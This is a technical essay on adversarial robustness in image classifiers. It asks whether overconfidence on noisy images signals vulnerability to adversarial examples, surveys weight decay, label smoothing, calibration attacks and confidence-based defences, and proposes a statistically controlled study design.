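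The scaling argument extends to some deep networks. Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If such a network has l layers and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying all its weights by λ multiplies its logits by λˡ. Halving every weight in such a network with four layers divides the logits by 16, as a temperature of 16 would.

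Weight decay can therefore lower confidence and move the decision boundary at the same time, so too little weight decay is a good candidate for a common cause of overconfidence and vulnerability to adversarial examples. If adding weight decay makes a model more robust, that doesn't show that the lower confidence was responsible.

### What weight decay did to real networks

The linear experiments reused Goodfellow and colleagues' task of telling handwritten threes from sevens, on which they had reported a classifier with 1.6% error on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. A classifier trained from scratch with strong weight decay had about 4% error on clean images and 64% under the same attack. Penalising the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares cut the error under attack to 43%, probably because FGSM lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Regularisation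 evidently moved the boundary here, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 2.4 points.

Adversarial training did even better against FGSM, with 71% accuracy. But the resulting classifier relied on a few very large weights, and setting a few well-chosen pixels to white reduced its accuracy to chance.

On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer network with and without weight decay, using label smoothing and adversarial training on both versions. The original 2018 paper lacked this comparison. Under 20 steps of PGD, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points at perturbation limits below 16/255. It also raised the network's confidence on fooling images from 32%–63% to 41%–81%.

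These ranges cover only ten images per network, one for each class, and the noise came to resemble training photographs on both networks, so some of the extra confidence may be justified. Still, the change that made the network harder to fool also raised its confidence on these images, which was supposed to be a sign of vulnerability.

The large adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues shows the same mismatch. After a single gradient step from noise, the gap between its two highest probabilities was more than twice as large as for the small network with weight decay, yet it was more accurate under PGD up to a perturbation limit of about 40/255. The small network was more accurate above that limit, and also when Galloway's group randomly swapped pixels within each photograph. With 26% of the pixels swapped, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the large network. The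 network that was less confident on noise thus tolerated heavy random damage better but was easier to fool with small deliberate changes.

Tests with AutoAttack confirm that weight decay during adversarial training affects robustness. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, raised weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 on a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 46.4% to 52.2%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. With less weight decay, robust accuracy on test images also peaked earlier in training and then fell, a sign of overfitting.

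That supports the 2018 claim's emphasis on regularisation, but not necessarily its emphasis on confidence. The networks in this experiment use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values to a standard size and so cancels much of the effect of smaller weights. The rule that logits shrink by λˡ therefore doesn't apply to them, and Pang and colleagues did not compare the networks' calibration.

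Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, went further by adjusting weight decay at every training step, so that its pull on the weights stays in proportion to the pull of the classification loss. If λ is the strength of the decay, c a constant and ∇L the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the weights, the rule is

λ = c · ‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖

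Compared with the best fixed setting found on CIFAR-10, this reduced the norm of the weights from 35.6 to 7.1. It also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since Pang and colleagues had reached 52.2% with a fixed setting on a slightly deeper network. The change in the norm also predicts the size of the gain poorly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by 3 points, while on flower photographs the norm fell by less than a third and robust accuracy rose by 7 points. If networks were fragile because of the scale of their weights, the larger reduction should have helped more.

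### Label smoothing, mixup and ensembles under attack

Label smoothing acts on confidence more directly, because it trains the network not to give any class a probability of 100%. It does not protect a network whose training is otherwise ordinary. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks broke such networks when they were adapted to the defence or run for more steps.

Adding label smoothing to adversarial training slightly improved accuracy under attack. With a smoothing strength of 0.2, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.5% to 49.2% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.2% to 53.0% for a wide ResNet. At 0.4, the gains shrank to 0.3 and 0.5 points. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, but the comparison is somewhat more precise because both versions were tested on the same images.

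Pang and colleagues suggest that the gain from label smoothing comes from better-calibrated confidence. That seems doubtful, because most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the *RobustBench* analysis were already underconfident on clean images, so lowering their confidence further would make their calibration worse. If the gain is real, label smoothing more likely helps as weight decay does, by letting easy images keep influencing training.

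In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, Mixup improved calibration but not resistance to attack, so this result doesn't support a causal link either. The test could have missed a small benefit, but not a large one.

A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. It often improves calibration a great deal, as Qin and colleagues found on corrupted images. Averaging can also move the decision boundary. Suppose each of five linear classifiers has weights with two perpendicular parts, each of norm 4, one shared by all five and one unique to that classifier. Only the shared part helps to recognise photographs, and it gives a typical photograph a margin of 2. Each classifier has a total norm of 5.66, so its boundary is 0.35 from the photograph. Averaging the logits makes the unique parts partly cancel, which lowers the norm to 4.38 and raises the distance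 to 0.46.

But even a thousand such classifiers could not push the boundary beyond 0.5, because the common part never cancels. The common part is probably large in practice, since adversarial examples transfer so well between networks trained on the same images. An ensemble could therefore be much better calibrated than its members but only a little harder to fool.

### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

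Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, designed two methods that, unlike the methods above, are meant to reduce confidence on noise. They first proved that the structure of the usual kind of network makes it highly confident far from the training images.

A ReLU network divides the space of images into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the pixel values. Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The regions are convex and there are only finitely many of them, so the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on the logits are

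z(αx) = αVx + a

where V and a are constants for that region. The class with the largest entry in Vx pulls away from the others at a steady rate, so its probability approaches 1. With two classes and a margin that grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, confidence reaches about 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The proof holds for almost every starting image, provided that V doesn't contain identical rows for two classes. Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect. A temperature of 10 only means that α has to be about ten times as large.

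Hein and colleagues also proved the reverse for RBF networks, whose class probabilities approach equality far from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier test of an RBF network on noise was consistent with this.

The theorem strengthens the old argument about empty space, but it applies to every ReLU network that meets the condition on V, including adversarially trained ones, so it can't explain why some networks are easier to fool than others. It also allows pixel values to grow without limit, while those of real images stay between 0 and 1. Overconfidence persists within that range, though. When Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident and then projected the pixel values back into the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% on 99.9% of the images.

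### Training for low confidence on noise

The simpler of the two methods is *confidence enhancing data augmentation*, or CEDA. Half of each training batch consists of photographs and the other half of noise images Z, made by shuffling the pixels of photographs or drawing random values, and then blurring the result. The network minimises

average of L(x, y) + average of log(maxₖ pₖ(Z))

The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability, which is 10% each for CIFAR-10.

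*Adversarial confidence enhancing training*, or ACET, also lowers the network's confidence on images close to each noise image. Before each update, 40 steps of PGD search for the change of up to 0.3 per pixel value that makes the network most confident, and the update then lowers its confidence on the changed image. This resembles adversarial training, except that the search starts from noise instead of a photograph. Neither method trains the network on attacked photographs.

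The table gives average confidence for three CIFAR-10 networks, all with a test error between 8.4% and 8.9%.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Attacked test photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

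CEDA comes close to a direct test of whether lowering confidence on plain noise makes a network harder to fool. It cut that confidence from 82.5% to the minimum possible, but average confidence on attacked photographs stayed at 100%. The attack lowers the probability of the true class, so the network was almost certainly giving wrong labels with complete confidence. The attack's limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, so a milder attack might have revealed some benefit. But the network was also still 98.5% confident on optimised noise, which suggests the network had learnt little more than to recognise the noise it was trained on.

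ACET's results are harder to interpret. It reduced confidence on attacked photographs to 63.3%, and to 36.9% on SVHN, but only to 86.3% on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues treat this as a welcome side effect. Their main results include the network's confidence on attacked photographs but not its accuracy, so the network may just be making its mistakes with less confidence. The attack may also have worked less well, because training to keep confidence flat around noise might make gradients less useful elsewhere. AutoAttack, which was developed later, could help separate these possibilities.

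The second row of the table shows that neither method much changed the network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, even though the network had never learnt their classes. Lowering confidence on noise therefore does not necessarily lower it on photographs. It may not lower it on photographs with added noise either, but Hein and colleagues did not test those.

### Using low confidence to reject attacks

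*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked photographs. The classifier then rejects any image on which its confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 60%, it would reject a photograph of a cat that an attack had caused it to label "dog" with 35% confidence. To succeed, an attacker must both cause a wrong label and keep the confidence above the threshold. In the undefended networks that Kalita and Singh tested, PGD usually did both, since attacked images tended to get higher confidence than clean ones.

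The researchers tested the method against seven attacks, which they had modified to target high confidence directly, using up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps. They scored it by the worst result across all the attacks. Although training used only L∞ attacks, the method also improved robustness to larger changes, changes limited in other ways and corrupted images. Accuracy was higher than with standard adversarial training.

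Reducing overconfidence makes a classifier harder to fool here, but only because of the confidence threshold. Without the threshold, the classifier still labels the photograph of the cat "dog". The low confidence also seems to extend to corrupted images and images optimised from noise. But the training lowered confidence on attacked photographs at the same time, so the method's success doesn't establish that overconfidence on noise makes a network vulnerable.

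If a classifier rejects images it is uncertain about, attackers can also make it reject good images by lowering its confidence in the correct labels.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that distorts a model's confidence without changing its predictions. The attack computes how each pixel value affects confidence in the predicted label. It then shifts every value by the maximum allowed amount to lower confidence if the label is correct or raise it if the label is wrong. Whenever the shift changes the predicted label, the attack halves the shift and tries again.

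They measured the damage by ranking predictions from most to least confident, computing the error rate among the predictions above each possible cut-off, and averaging these rates. On EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet network with 77.7% accuracy, the average was 6.9% before the attack, 29.2% with a limit of 0.0005, and 55.3% with a limit of 0.005. A random ranking would score about 22%, so under attack, ranking by confidence was worse than ranking at random. At the larger limit, almost all of the most confident fifth of the predictions were wrong, though accuracy was still 77.7%.

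The larger perturbation limit is about 1.3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, far below the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. The smaller limit is an eighth of a step, so saving the image in such a file would erase the perturbation. That attack works only if the attacker can feed values directly to the network.

Ensembles resisted the smallest changes better than a single model did. With changes limited to 0.0005, a single ResNet-50 scored 26.9% and an average of ten scored 13.4%, where lower is better. At a limit of 0.005, the scores were 55.5% and 51.1%, so the ensemble gave little extra protection.

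Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, aimed at calibration instead of ranking. One of their attacks makes a network underconfident on every image, another makes it overconfident, and a combined version lowers confidence in correct labels and raises it in wrong ones. In theory, the combined attack can raise ECE to

1 − q/K

for a network with accuracy q and K classes. Correct predictions can't fall below a confidence of 1/K, which leaves a gap of 1 − 1/K, while wrong predictions can reach 100% and leave a gap of 1.

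On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy started with an ECE of 0.05. The attack for underconfidence raised this to 0.54 by cutting average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5%. The attack for overconfidence raised average confidence to 99.6% but ECE only to 0.12, because a network can't be overconfident by more than its error rate. An accurate network is therefore much more vulnerable to attacks that make it underconfident. Starting from 90% confidence, the attacker also needed fewer queries to the network to lower confidence by ten points (8.5 on average) than to raise it by the same amount (36.5).

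### Steep logits as a common cause

A linear example suggests a possible link between these attacks and ordinary adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier labels one image correctly with a margin of 2 and another wrongly with a margin of 0.5. If its weight norm is 4, changing an image by a length of 0.1 can shift its margin by 0.4. An attacker can then bring the margins to 1.6 and 0.9, and the classifier is still more confident in the correct label. With a norm of 8 and the same starting margins, the attacker can bring them to 1.2 and 1.3, so the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label.

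The steeper classifier in the earlier example is more overconfident on noisy photographs, and its decision boundary is also half as far from each image. A network whose logits change steeply relative to its margins would therefore be easier to fool, more overconfident on noisy photographs, and easier to manipulate in its confidence. If steepness is the common cause, adversarial training should protect confidence as well as labels, because it forces the logits to change less around photographs. Improving calibration alone should not protect either.

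The evidence on adversarial training is mostly favourable. An appendix to *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* tests an EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy. When changes to the image were limited to 0.0005, the model's average error rate across cut-offs rose from 7.3% to 14.5%, while that of the ordinary version rose from 6.9% to 29.2%. At a limit of 0.005, the rates reached 57.0% with AdvProp and 55.3% without it. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that adversarial training gives no significant protection. That is fair for the larger limit, but at the smaller one the error rate rose by about two thirds less with AdvProp.

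Obadinma and colleagues used standard PGD adversarial training and found a clearer benefit. The table gives the ECE of ResNet-50 networks before and after the combined attack. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects, and GTSRB photographs of German traffic signs.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 → 0.61 | 0.04 → 0.40 | 0.02 → 0.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.03 → 0.64 | 0.01 → 0.35 | 0.02 → 0.40 |
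| Trained on label-changing attacks | 0.04 → 0.43 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.16 |
| Trained on calibration attacks | 0.05 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.26 | 0.02 → 0.32 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images in two of the three cases but gave almost no protection under attack, as one would expect if calibration were a symptom. Training against label-changing attacks protected confidence better than training against the calibration attacks themselves. This makes more sense if confidence and labels both depend on how steep the logits are than if they fail for separate reasons. To resist an attack that must cross the decision boundary, the network has to flatten its logits over a greater distance. The protection came with a drop in CIFAR-100 accuracy from 88% to 79%. It was also weaker on a vision transformer, where the ECE after the attack was 0.52 with adversarial training and 0.62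 without it.

Three networks from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100 show more clearly that a model can be poorly calibrated and still hard to manipulate. Their ECE was between 0.14 and 0.19 before the attack, about three times that of the undefended ResNet-50, but rose only to between 0.21 and 0.25 afterwards. If miscalibration made models vulnerable, these networks should have been easier to manipulate. The results might still be consistent with overconfidence causing vulnerability if these networks were underconfident, as robust networks often are.

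How steep the logits are near photographs determines little about their values far away, among images that began as noise. If this steepness causes both vulnerability and overconfidence, then vulnerability should be linked to overconfidence on noisy photographs but not to confidence on pure noise. This fits CEDA's failure to lower confidence on attacked photographs, and the behavior of the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, which resist small changes to photographs but are still completely confident on fooling images. But a noisy photograph is usually much farther from the original than an attacked one, so the link between vulnerability and overconfidence on noisy photographs could be weak.

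## How to test the claim

The 2018 claim can be refuted only if it specifies which networks to compare. A suitable version is that, among image classifiers with the same architecture family, kind of training, clean accuracy and noise error rate, those with a higher rescaled noise calibration error have decision boundaries closer to their images. Galloway and colleagues set no such conditions. Without these conditions, overconfidence on noise could correlate with vulnerability only because both correlate with something easier to measure.

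No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this version of the claim in full. The largest relevant comparison, by Hesse and colleagues, measured calibration on clean images and used plain correlations. Other studies have carried out smaller parts of the design below.

### Measuring overconfidence and vulnerability

The predictor is the rescaled noise calibration error, the calibration error left on noisy images after temperature scaling on clean ones. The researchers would measure it at four noise levels, say σ = 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for pixel values from 0 to 1, and average the results. They should fix the levels before attacking any network, so that they can't pick the levels that give the best correlation. They should add the noise in memory, because compressing noisy images can drastically change a network's errors. They should also report the signed gap between confidence and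 accuracy, since a high calibration error can come from underconfidence.

The main outcome is the median boundary distance. Robust accuracy isn't enough on its own, because it barely distinguishes between networks that haven't had adversarial training. For each image that a network classifies correctly, the researchers would run two minimum-change attacks, Carlini-Wagner and FAB, and keep the shorter distance. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) counts misclassified images as having a distance of zero, but that would make the outcome depend partly on clean accuracy.

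The second outcome is robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding standard. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of 49 published defences, and that the drop was more than 30 percentage points for eight of them. The test should also include an adaptive attack, designed for the particular network by someone who knows how it works.

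The test must use the same images for every network, because the choice of images can affect their ranking. When Li and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank ImageNet networks on 10,000 randomly chosen test images, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.91 with the ranking from all 50,000.

The researchers would then repeat each attack after recalibration, since badly scaled logits can keep an attack from finding adversarial examples. Fitting a temperature on clean data may not be enough. Raina and colleagues shrank the logits of a text classifier that had 20.1% accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack, and its accuracy appeared to rise to 32.2%. Ordinary recalibration lowered the measured accuracy only to 31.5%, but searching for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 22.0%. Many adversarially trained image classifiers are underconfident, so the study should include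 this search.

### Why each control matters

*Clean accuracy* can explain much of the difference in robustness between networks. Kalita and Singh tested whether the stability of 13 networks' predictions under mild changes to clean images predicted their accuracy on corrupted images. Clean accuracy alone ranked the networks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. After they controlled for it, the correlation between stability and accuracy on corrupted images was only 0.08.

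*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem among thousands of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in design. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, ECE on clean images correlated strongly with accuracy under attack and on corrupted images, but also with clean accuracy. Most of these correlations disappeared when the sample included less accurate networks. The correlation with accuracy under PGD remained, which supports some link between calibration and vulnerability, although badly scaled logits can make attacks like PGD less effective.

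The *noise error rate* matters most, because it is part of the predictor. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, then

calibration error in noise = average confidence + noise error rate − 1

If two networks both average 80% confidence on noisy images but have error rates of 25% and 35%, their calibration errors are 5 and 15 percentage points. The second looks more overconfident only because it makes more mistakes. Holding the error rate fixed removes this effect.

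Researchers should control for architecture family and adversarial training, because existing comparisons show that each can change both calibration and vulnerability at once. They should also analyse defended and undefended networks separately, in case a correlation across the whole sample doesn't appear within either group.

### A correlation that disappears

In this invented example, eight networks share an architecture, a type of training and a clean accuracy. The calibration error is the rescaled one.

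| Network | Noise error rate | Calibration error in noise | Median boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 4 points | 0.26 |
| B | 15% | 5 points | 0.30 |
| C | 18% | 3 points | 0.28 |
| D | 22% | 8 points | 0.21 |
| E | 25% | 10 points | 0.23 |
| F | 29% | 7 points | 0.16 |
| G | 34% | 13 points | 0.14 |
| H | 40% | 16 points | 0.18 |

Rank the networks from 1 to 8 on each measure, with the shortest distance counting as the most vulnerable. The rank correlation between calibration error and vulnerability is 0.714, which looks like good support for the 2018 claim. But the noise error rate has a correlation of 0.857 with calibration error and 0.833 with vulnerability. The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is

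r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

When we control for the noise error rate, the numerator of the partial correlation between calibration error and vulnerability is 0.714 − 0.857 × 0.833 = 0, so calibration error adds no information about the ranking. If we control for calibration error instead, the noise error rate still has a correlation of 0.61 with vulnerability.

With several control variables, the researchers would convert every measure to ranks, use the controls to predict the ranks for calibration error and for vulnerability, and correlate the two sets of residuals.

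### How many networks the study needs

Fisher's transformation gives a standard approximation for the sample size. To detect a partial correlation r with k controls, at 5% significance and with 80% power, the number of independent networks is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3 + k

For r = 0.3, atanh(r) is 0.31 and the squared term is about 82. The three numerical controls are clean accuracy, noise error rate and whether the network had adversarial training, so n is 88. Rank correlations vary slightly more than ordinary ones, which raises n to about 93. By the same formula, a test on 17 networks, the number of CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues used, could reliably detect only a partial correlation of about 0.69 or more.

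The same 88 networks could also be used to refute the claim. A non-significant result would not be enough, so the researchers should name in advance the smallest correlation they would count as support, such as 0.3. A 95% confidence interval entirely below that value would refute the claim. If the true correlation is zero, 88 independent networks give an 80% chance of this result.

Networks from one family are not independent, since they share a design and often a training recipe. With m networks from each family, the required number of networks grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, where ρ₁ is the correlation in calibration error between networks in the same family and ρ₂ is the same correlation for boundary distance. The next table assumes both are 0.5.

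| Networks per family | Factor | Networks needed | Families needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 110 | 55 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 154 | 39 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 242 | 31 |

Adding networks from new families is therefore more efficient than adding more networks from the same family. Copies of one network trained from different random seeds add almost nothing to the total.

To control for family, the researchers would subtract each family's average from every measure, so that they compare each network only with others in the same family. This raises the number of networks required by one for every family after the first. With 39 families, the analysis would require 126 networks, so four from each family would be enough for both this analysis and one across families. Testing defended and undefended networks separately would require nearly twice as many.

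For the confidence interval, the researchers could adapt the method of Kalita and Singh, who repeatedly resampled their configurations, then the seeds within each, then the images, but resample families in the first step. They should also check whether the result depends on any one network. In Kalita and Singh's study, stability on clean images correlated at 0.79 with how well networks held up on corrupted images relative to their clean accuracy. When they removed one badly calibrated network and refitted the baseline, the correlation fell to 0.19.

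A second statistic measures whether calibration error helps predict boundary distance for a new kind of network. The researchers would leave out one family of networks, fit a formula on the rest that predicts boundary distance from the controls, and measure its error on the family they left out. They would then add calibration error to the formula and see whether the predictions improve. The gain may be small even if the claim is true, because a partial correlation of 0.3 means that calibration error accounts for only 9% of the variance left unexplained by the controls.

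Kalita and Singh wrote five predictions before running their attacks and reported which failed. A study of this claim should do the same, because there are many noise levels, attacks and controls to choose from, and some combination could easily support the claim by chance.

### Changing only the confidence in noise

To find out whether overconfidence is a cause of vulnerability, the researchers would train networks that differ only in a penalty on confidence in noise. One way is to borrow the penalty that Hein and colleagues applied to pure noise images and apply it to noisy photographs x + η instead:

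loss = average of L(x, y) + β · average of log(maxₖ pₖ(x + η))

A larger β pushes down confidence on noisy photographs more strongly. Testing four values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with ten seeds each would require training 40 networks. The networks with β = 0 should process the same noisy photographs during training, even though these don't affect their loss. Otherwise, batch normalisation would adjust to different images in those networks than in the others. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with adversarial training.

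With ten seeds per setting, the experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations between two settings. If the median boundary distance has a standard deviation of about 5% across seeds, the experiment could detect a change of about 7%.

The penalty has to lower the rescaled noise calibration error, since that is what the experiment is meant to change. It should also leave clean accuracy and the noise error rate roughly unchanged. If the noise error rate falls too, either drop could explain a longer boundary distance. Too large a β could make the networks underconfident, so the signed gap matters here too.

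Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, provide a good way to score such an experiment. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks, changed one training setting at a time over several seeds, and counted how often a measure ranked two runs in the wrong order. A tie counts as half an error, and pairs whose outcomes are too close to tell apart get little or no weight. An error rate of 50% is no better than guessing. One of their measures was calibration error, which they calculated from clean training images and used to predict accuracy loss on corrupted images. The same score would also work with rescaled noise calibration error as the measure and boundary distance as the outcome.

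### Which results would favour which view

| View | Calibration error in noise, no controls | With all controls | Larger penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 claim, with overconfidence as a cause | Higher error goes with a closer boundary | Link remains | Boundary moves away from the images |
| Errors in noise reveal vulnerability | Higher error goes with a closer boundary | Link disappears | Boundary moves only if the noise error rate changes |
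| Rescaling objection | No link, though raw overconfidence may show one | No link | Boundary stays put |
| Common cause, such as steep logits | Higher error goes with a closer boundary | Link may remain | Boundary stays put |

Galloway and colleagues predict that overconfidence on noisy images accompanies vulnerability to adversarial examples, which can be true even if overconfidence isn't the cause. If the link remained after the controls but the penalty didn't move the decision boundary, their prediction and their advice to measure confidence would still hold, but lowering confidence wouldn't cure the vulnerability.

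A common cause could also be hard to distinguish from the noise-error view. Steep logits raise both the noise error rate and overconfidence, so controlling for the error rate might remove the link between overconfidence and vulnerability under either explanation. Further training runs could test the two explanations by penalising how fast the logits change around each photograph. If steepness is the common cause, this penalty should both lower overconfidence in noise and move the decision boundary farther from the photographs.

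The 2018 claim would fail as a prediction if the confidence interval for the partial correlation lay entirely below 0.3 and calibration error did not improve predictions for the held-out families. An interval entirely between zero and 0.3 would mean that the link is real but weak.

### What a screening test must achieve

A correlation of 0.3 would be of little use to an engineer. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more overconfident of two networks would be easier to fool only about 60% of the time. Suppose half of all networks are vulnerable and the engineer wants to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the engineer would have to run a full attack on about 91% of all networks, so the test would save little work. With a correlation of 0.9, the engineer would have to attack about 62%.

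Scores that estimate robustness without running attacks already exist. The GREAT Score of Li and colleagues subtracts the runner-up class's probability from the correct class's, multiplies the difference by 1.25, and averages the results over artificially generated images, counting misclassified images as zero. Computing it took between 1/2,000 and 1/800 of the time AutoAttack needed. On 17 defended CIFAR-10 networks, its rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.66, or 0.90 after Li and colleagues used attack results to choose a temperature.

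This score treats *high* confidence in the right answer as a sign of robustness. It can't be a guaranteed lower limit on the average distance to the network's own decision boundary, although Li and colleagues present it as a guaranteed lower limit on the average distance to an error. With softmax probabilities, multiplying the logits by a large constant pushes the score for every correctly classified image towards 1.25 without moving the boundary. An undefended network with extreme confidence could therefore outscore a robust one. The correlation of 0.90 applies only to networks that already have a defence.

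Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, chose the temperature without running an attack, by picking the one at which the scores best matched the networks' clean accuracies. The correlation between the scores and robust accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.87. Clean accuracy evidently helps to rank defended networks, so a new test has to do better than clean accuracy alone.

A high correlation can also result from testing too few networks or using too weak an attack. *RDI* (2025) proposes a score based on how tightly a network groups images of the same class, which takes 1/30 as long as running the PGD attack. The paper reports a strong correlation between the score and attack success, but it tested only six architectures on most datasets. For CIFAR-10, its PGD attack took ten steps of 0.0025 with a limit of 0.1, so it could make at most a quarter of the change allowed.

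An even simpler test is to check whether a network had adversarial training. Nearly every network without it is vulnerable, so this check identifies most vulnerable networks without running them. To add useful information, a test of confidence on noise would have to find the vulnerable networks among those that had adversarial training.

A test should approve only a small share of vulnerable networks, perhaps 5% at most. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is below that, the test would have to flag 59 out of 59 vulnerable networks. The researchers would have to fix the threshold beforehand and take the networks from families they had not used to choose it.

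Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, set a comparable standard for single images. They started with a check that classifies 2,000 noisy copies of an image to guarantee that no small change can alter the majority label. They replaced it with a faster rule, which could be as simple as approving images above a certain confidence, and tuned it so that on average at most 5% of images would be both approved and successfully attacked. On ImageNet, the faster rule needed one pass through the network instead of 1,950, but it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full check. When they sent the rejected images on to the full check, total computation fell only by a factor of 2.5.

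Their 5% is a share of all images, and a similar rule for networks would be too lenient. If only 4% of the networks tested were vulnerable, a test that approved every network would satisfy the rule. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the ones used for tuning, and a network with a new design may not resemble them.

The test must also take less compute than a short attack. Running 20 steps of PGD on 200 images takes 4,000 forward passes and 4,000 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 12,000 forward passes. Measuring calibration error on 2,000 images, once clean and once at each of four noise levels, takes 10,000. The two take almost the same compute, but the attack's result is much more conclusive. If the attack succeeds on most of the 200 images, the network is vulnerable, whereas a poor calibration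 score is only a reason to suspect that it is.

Confirming that a network is robust takes far more computation than showing that it is vulnerable, because each image that survives has to go through every attack in AutoAttack and then an adaptive attack. A quick test could save the most computation when used to confirm robustness, but approving a vulnerable network by mistake would also do the most harm.

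Noise tests may be most useful when the tester can't compute gradients. Li and colleagues needed only the returned probabilities to score six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Those probabilities are also enough for temperature scaling, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant that doesn't affect softmax. Attacks are possible without gradients too. With just 100 queries per image, Li and colleagues used the Square attack to lower one service's accuracy on faces with glasses to 65.8%.
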